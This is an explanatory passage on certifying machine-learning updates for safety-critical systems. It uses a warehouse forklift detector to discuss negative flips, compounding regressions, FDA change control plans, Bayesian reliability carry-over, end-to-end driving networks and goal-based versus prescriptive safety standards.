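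### Why can a better model fail on cases the old one handled?

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how common these flips are on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing the overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with one of these still caused negative flips on 3%.

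This happens because many different sets of weights reach about the same low average error but differ in which images they get wrong.

When a model is updated, the change in its error rate is the share of cases that flip from right to wrong (negative flips) minus the share the update corrects. In one experiment, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared an old model with a new one that had also learned additional categories. On the old categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32% even though 6.14% of cases were negative flips, so the update must have corrected 9.37%. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have seen an improvement of about three points and missed the new errors.

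These percentages don't apply to the forklift, whose detector makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 100,000 people and the new one misses 50, but the old one would have found 40 of those 50. If all 40 are dock workers in yellow rain jackets, the dock has become more dangerous even though the overall miss rate has halved. The dock workers may also have learned to trust the truck to stop for them.

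The scanner can make the effect much worse. With the old detector and independent failures, both channels failed together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Suppose the new detector misses half as many people, but one in 1,000 of its misses also defeats the scanner. The rate is then

10 × 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The more accurate detector has made the truck 50 times more dangerous and taken it over the SIL 2 limit.

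Still, refusing every update with a negative flip would be a mistake. Keeping the old model avoids all flips but leaves its known misses in place. If the new misses are scattered and the scanner catches them as often as before, the update will probably prevent injuries.

An update can also weaken a model without causing errors in ordinary tests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases where the new model loses the old one's resistance to small changes to the input. The forklift's engineers would therefore also need to repeat their tests with dust and glare.

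### Can the builder predict or prevent these failures?

Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips in language models. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence predicted flips best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing how the two versions rated an answer helped more often, but no signal worked best everywhere. The flips also weren't confined to the questions that were hardest for the old model. If detectors behave similarly, the forklift's engineers can't limit their tests to difficult photographs.

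Training can reduce the number of flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for differing from the old one, especially on images the old one had got right. In a test with identical network designs, flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the answers of many networks reduced flips to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

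Sheng and Lu also suggest sending risky cases back to the old model. The forklift's builder could go further by running both detectors and braking if either finds a person. The truck would then stop for everyone the old detector could find, so the evidence about its miss rate would carry over, provided the old detector still ran fast enough. But the truck would also brake for both detectors' false alarms, and the builder couldn't add another detector with every update.

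### Freezing the model or updating the safety case

The simplest answer is to keep the same weights for the life of the truck, so that the operating hours add up and the assessor has only one detector to judge. But the detector will keep missing workers in dark coats, so the warehouse may need permanent speed limits or a rule about bright clothing.

The warehouse can also change while the detector stays frozen. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that proposes a way to supervise robots after approval, treats a changed environment as a separate problem from a changed model. If the surroundings drift from those in which the robot was approved, Eide and Holt want the operator to have it approved again or change the permitted conditions. For the forklift, new lighting might be enough to require this, even though the detector's weights are unchanged.

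If the builder updates the detector, engineers use impact analysis to determine which claims the change could affect, and therefore which tests they must repeat in regression testing. The analysis can often exclude most of a conventional program but almost none of the detector, so its main use here is to show which evidence about the rest of the system is still valid.

The builder can then update the safety case by marking each claim as unchanged, needing new evidence, or no longer applicable. Eide and Holt add that any confirmed failure that led to a new approval must become a compulsory test for the next version. The failure involving the worker in the dark coat would therefore lead to a permanent test with similar people, whom the developers must keep out of the training data.

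If the builder compares each update only with the previous version, small losses can add up. Suppose the approved detector misses one person in 2,000, and the assessor accepts each update if its miss rate is no more than 10% worse than the previous one. After eight updates, the miss rate could be 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times the original, which is above the limit of one in 1,000. Eide and Holt avoid this by measuring the distance from the approved baseline, but they concede that no single number captures it, so their method has to rely on several indirect measurements.

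### Approving a range of changes in advance

American medical device makers can get some updates approved in advance. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. The FDA finalised an exception for devices with AI in December 2024. Under the current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

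A plan for the forklift might allow the builder to retrain the same network with more photographs from the same camera. Using a new camera or a different type of network, or removing the scanner, would need a new approval. The validation method might require a test with 3,000 new people and no misses, a replay of all recorded encounters and a new search for situations in which both channels fail. The assessment of effects would cover extra false alarms and how to restore the old version if something went wrong.

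Such a plan saves repeated approvals, but the builder still has to do all the tests. It also needs a limit on attempts. A detector that misses exactly one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test with 3,000 people. If the builder trains 14 detectors like that and tests each on new people, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The assessor should therefore see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

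Medical plans are an imperfect model for functional safety, because a doctor may notice when a device gives an odd result, whereas no one checks the forklift's output before it brakes. But the idea doesn't depend on medicine, and Eide and Holt propose it for robots that keep learning.

### How much confidence can a new version inherit?

If the old detector worked well for millions of hours, that should give some confidence in a similar new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a cautious way to combine the old system's record with an assessor's confidence that the new one is better. They also warn against using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one, because this is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable.

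An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the assessor thought there was an 80% chance that the old truck had 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and a 20% chance that it had 10⁻⁵, which is far above the SIL 2 limit. If she uses these beliefs for the new truck, then after 300,000 clean hours her confidence that it meets the limit is

(0.8 × e^(−0.03)) ÷ (0.8 × e^(−0.03) + 0.2 × e^(−3)) ≈ 0.99

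But suppose the update would have improved a bad truck from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a good one by almost nothing. The new truck is then better in either case. A bad one still breaks the limit, though, and the improvement makes it harder to detect, because its chance of passing the test rises from e^(−3) to e^(−0.6). The assessor's confidence should therefore be only 0.88.

For a retrained detector, the assessor can't even be certain that the new version is better. She could use the old record to justify a limited prior belief, such as the 80% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁷ from the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, but the test would still take 100 trucks almost two years. Confidence carried over from an old version is useful when a product changes every few years, but it can't support a SIL 2 claim for a detector that changes every six months and has no scanner beside it.

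### When separate modules become one network

Retraining does not change the forklift's architecture. The detector still reports "person, 4 metres ahead", and the controller still determines whether to brake. Engineers can test the detector on photographs and the controller on the detector's reports. *Modular* cars also have separate parts for perception, planning and control. According to Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, this lets engineers trace an error to a module and replace one module without extensive changes to the others.

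If the builder replaced both the detector and the controller with an end-to-end network, which turns images directly into driving commands, nobody could measure whether it misses one person in 1,000, because its output doesn't include detections of people. The controller's tests would no longer apply either. Most of the hazard analysis would still apply, but the builder would have to write new requirements for the whole truck, such as how often it may fail to stop for someone, and add hazards such as an unexpected swerve.

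Kapse notes that a conventional detector passes on only a box and a label. The planner then receives the same input for a person looking at a phone as for a person watching the truck. An end-to-end network can use the difference, so it might drive more safely while being harder to assess.

Even a network divided into parts may have no usable interface between them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested a driving system whose perception part passes a list of learned numbers to the part that drives. They changed only the perception part and measured a driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other mistakes.

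| Change to the perception part | Driving part unchanged | Driving part retrained | Small translation layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.58 | – | – |
| Same training from a new random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 98.51 |
| Different sensor arrangement | 15.31 | 97.56 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real streets, then used in the simulator | 34.76 | 35.10 | 89.88 |

In the second row, the new perception part had the same design, data and sensors as the old one, but the numbers it passed to the driving part no longer had the same meaning. By contrast, a report such as "person, 4 metres ahead" keeps its meaning from one version to the next.

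The translation layer, which converts the new numbers into the old ones, took 0.91 hours to make after the change of sensors, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. But the layer is another learned component that needs testing. The driving tests also covered only one kind of simulated situation, a right turn into dense traffic, so the scores are weak evidence of how the system would drive in general.

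Developers can keep some of the interfaces. Waymo trains its system end to end, but the system also outputs objects and road features that engineers and other software can check. A separate layer checks each planned path. That layer also uses AI, so it needs its own justification. Bansal and colleagues found that even TransFuser++, an end-to-end model not designed for such checks, provides obstacle and lane estimates that a safeguard can use. These outputs may be correct while the steering command is wrong, so developers still need to test how the car drives.

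According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that such systems alone couldn't meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios points out that stricter safety standards would also favour Waymo, which has done years of testing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports a narrower version of the concern. It finds that public evidence for end-to-end driving consists mostly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need separate mechanisms to monitor or limit the network.

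Researchers are also trying to adapt the assessment methods. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends hazard analysis to the internal layers of an end-to-end model and to every phase from data collection to use on the road. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses using data to define the interfaces between learned modules, so that assessors could still approve modules separately. According to the paper, current modular assurance is likely to reach its limits where the reasoning becomes circular. On the forklift, for example, the required detection distance depends on the speed the planner chooses, while the safe speed depends on the detector's range.

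### Should standards state goals or prescribe methods?

Standards can respond to fast-changing technology by stating goals and leaving the methods open. A requirement to show that the truck fails to stop for at most one person in ten million applies equally to a detector, an end-to-end network or a technology not yet invented. A table of recommended tests for one kind of network would not cover all of these. The 2002 rule for emergency stops partly took this approach, because it described how a controller must behave after a failure.

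However, goals require more judgement than prescribed methods. A small manufacturer that lacks the expertise to decide how to meet a goal may prefer a list of methods, and two assessors may accept different ways of meeting the same goal. The third edition of IEC 61508 contains more detailed competence requirements, and a goal-based standard would depend on these even more.

Defenders of prescriptive standards can add that revising them slowly filters out methods that don't last. Researchers proposed neuron coverage as a test measure in 2017, and by 2019 others had shown how easily tests could achieve it. If a standards committee had required it in 2018, manufacturers might still be reporting it.

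This is a good argument for waiting a few years, but not sixteen. Slow revision also keeps old methods in the tables after better ones have replaced them. A committee can reduce both problems by putting goals and lasting requirements, such as independent testing and records of the data, in the main standard, and methods in a separate document that it revises more often. The third edition partly does this by leaving the methods for learned software to TS 22440. That will help only if the committees revise TS 22440 every few years and IEC 61508 refers to its latest version instead of a fixed one.
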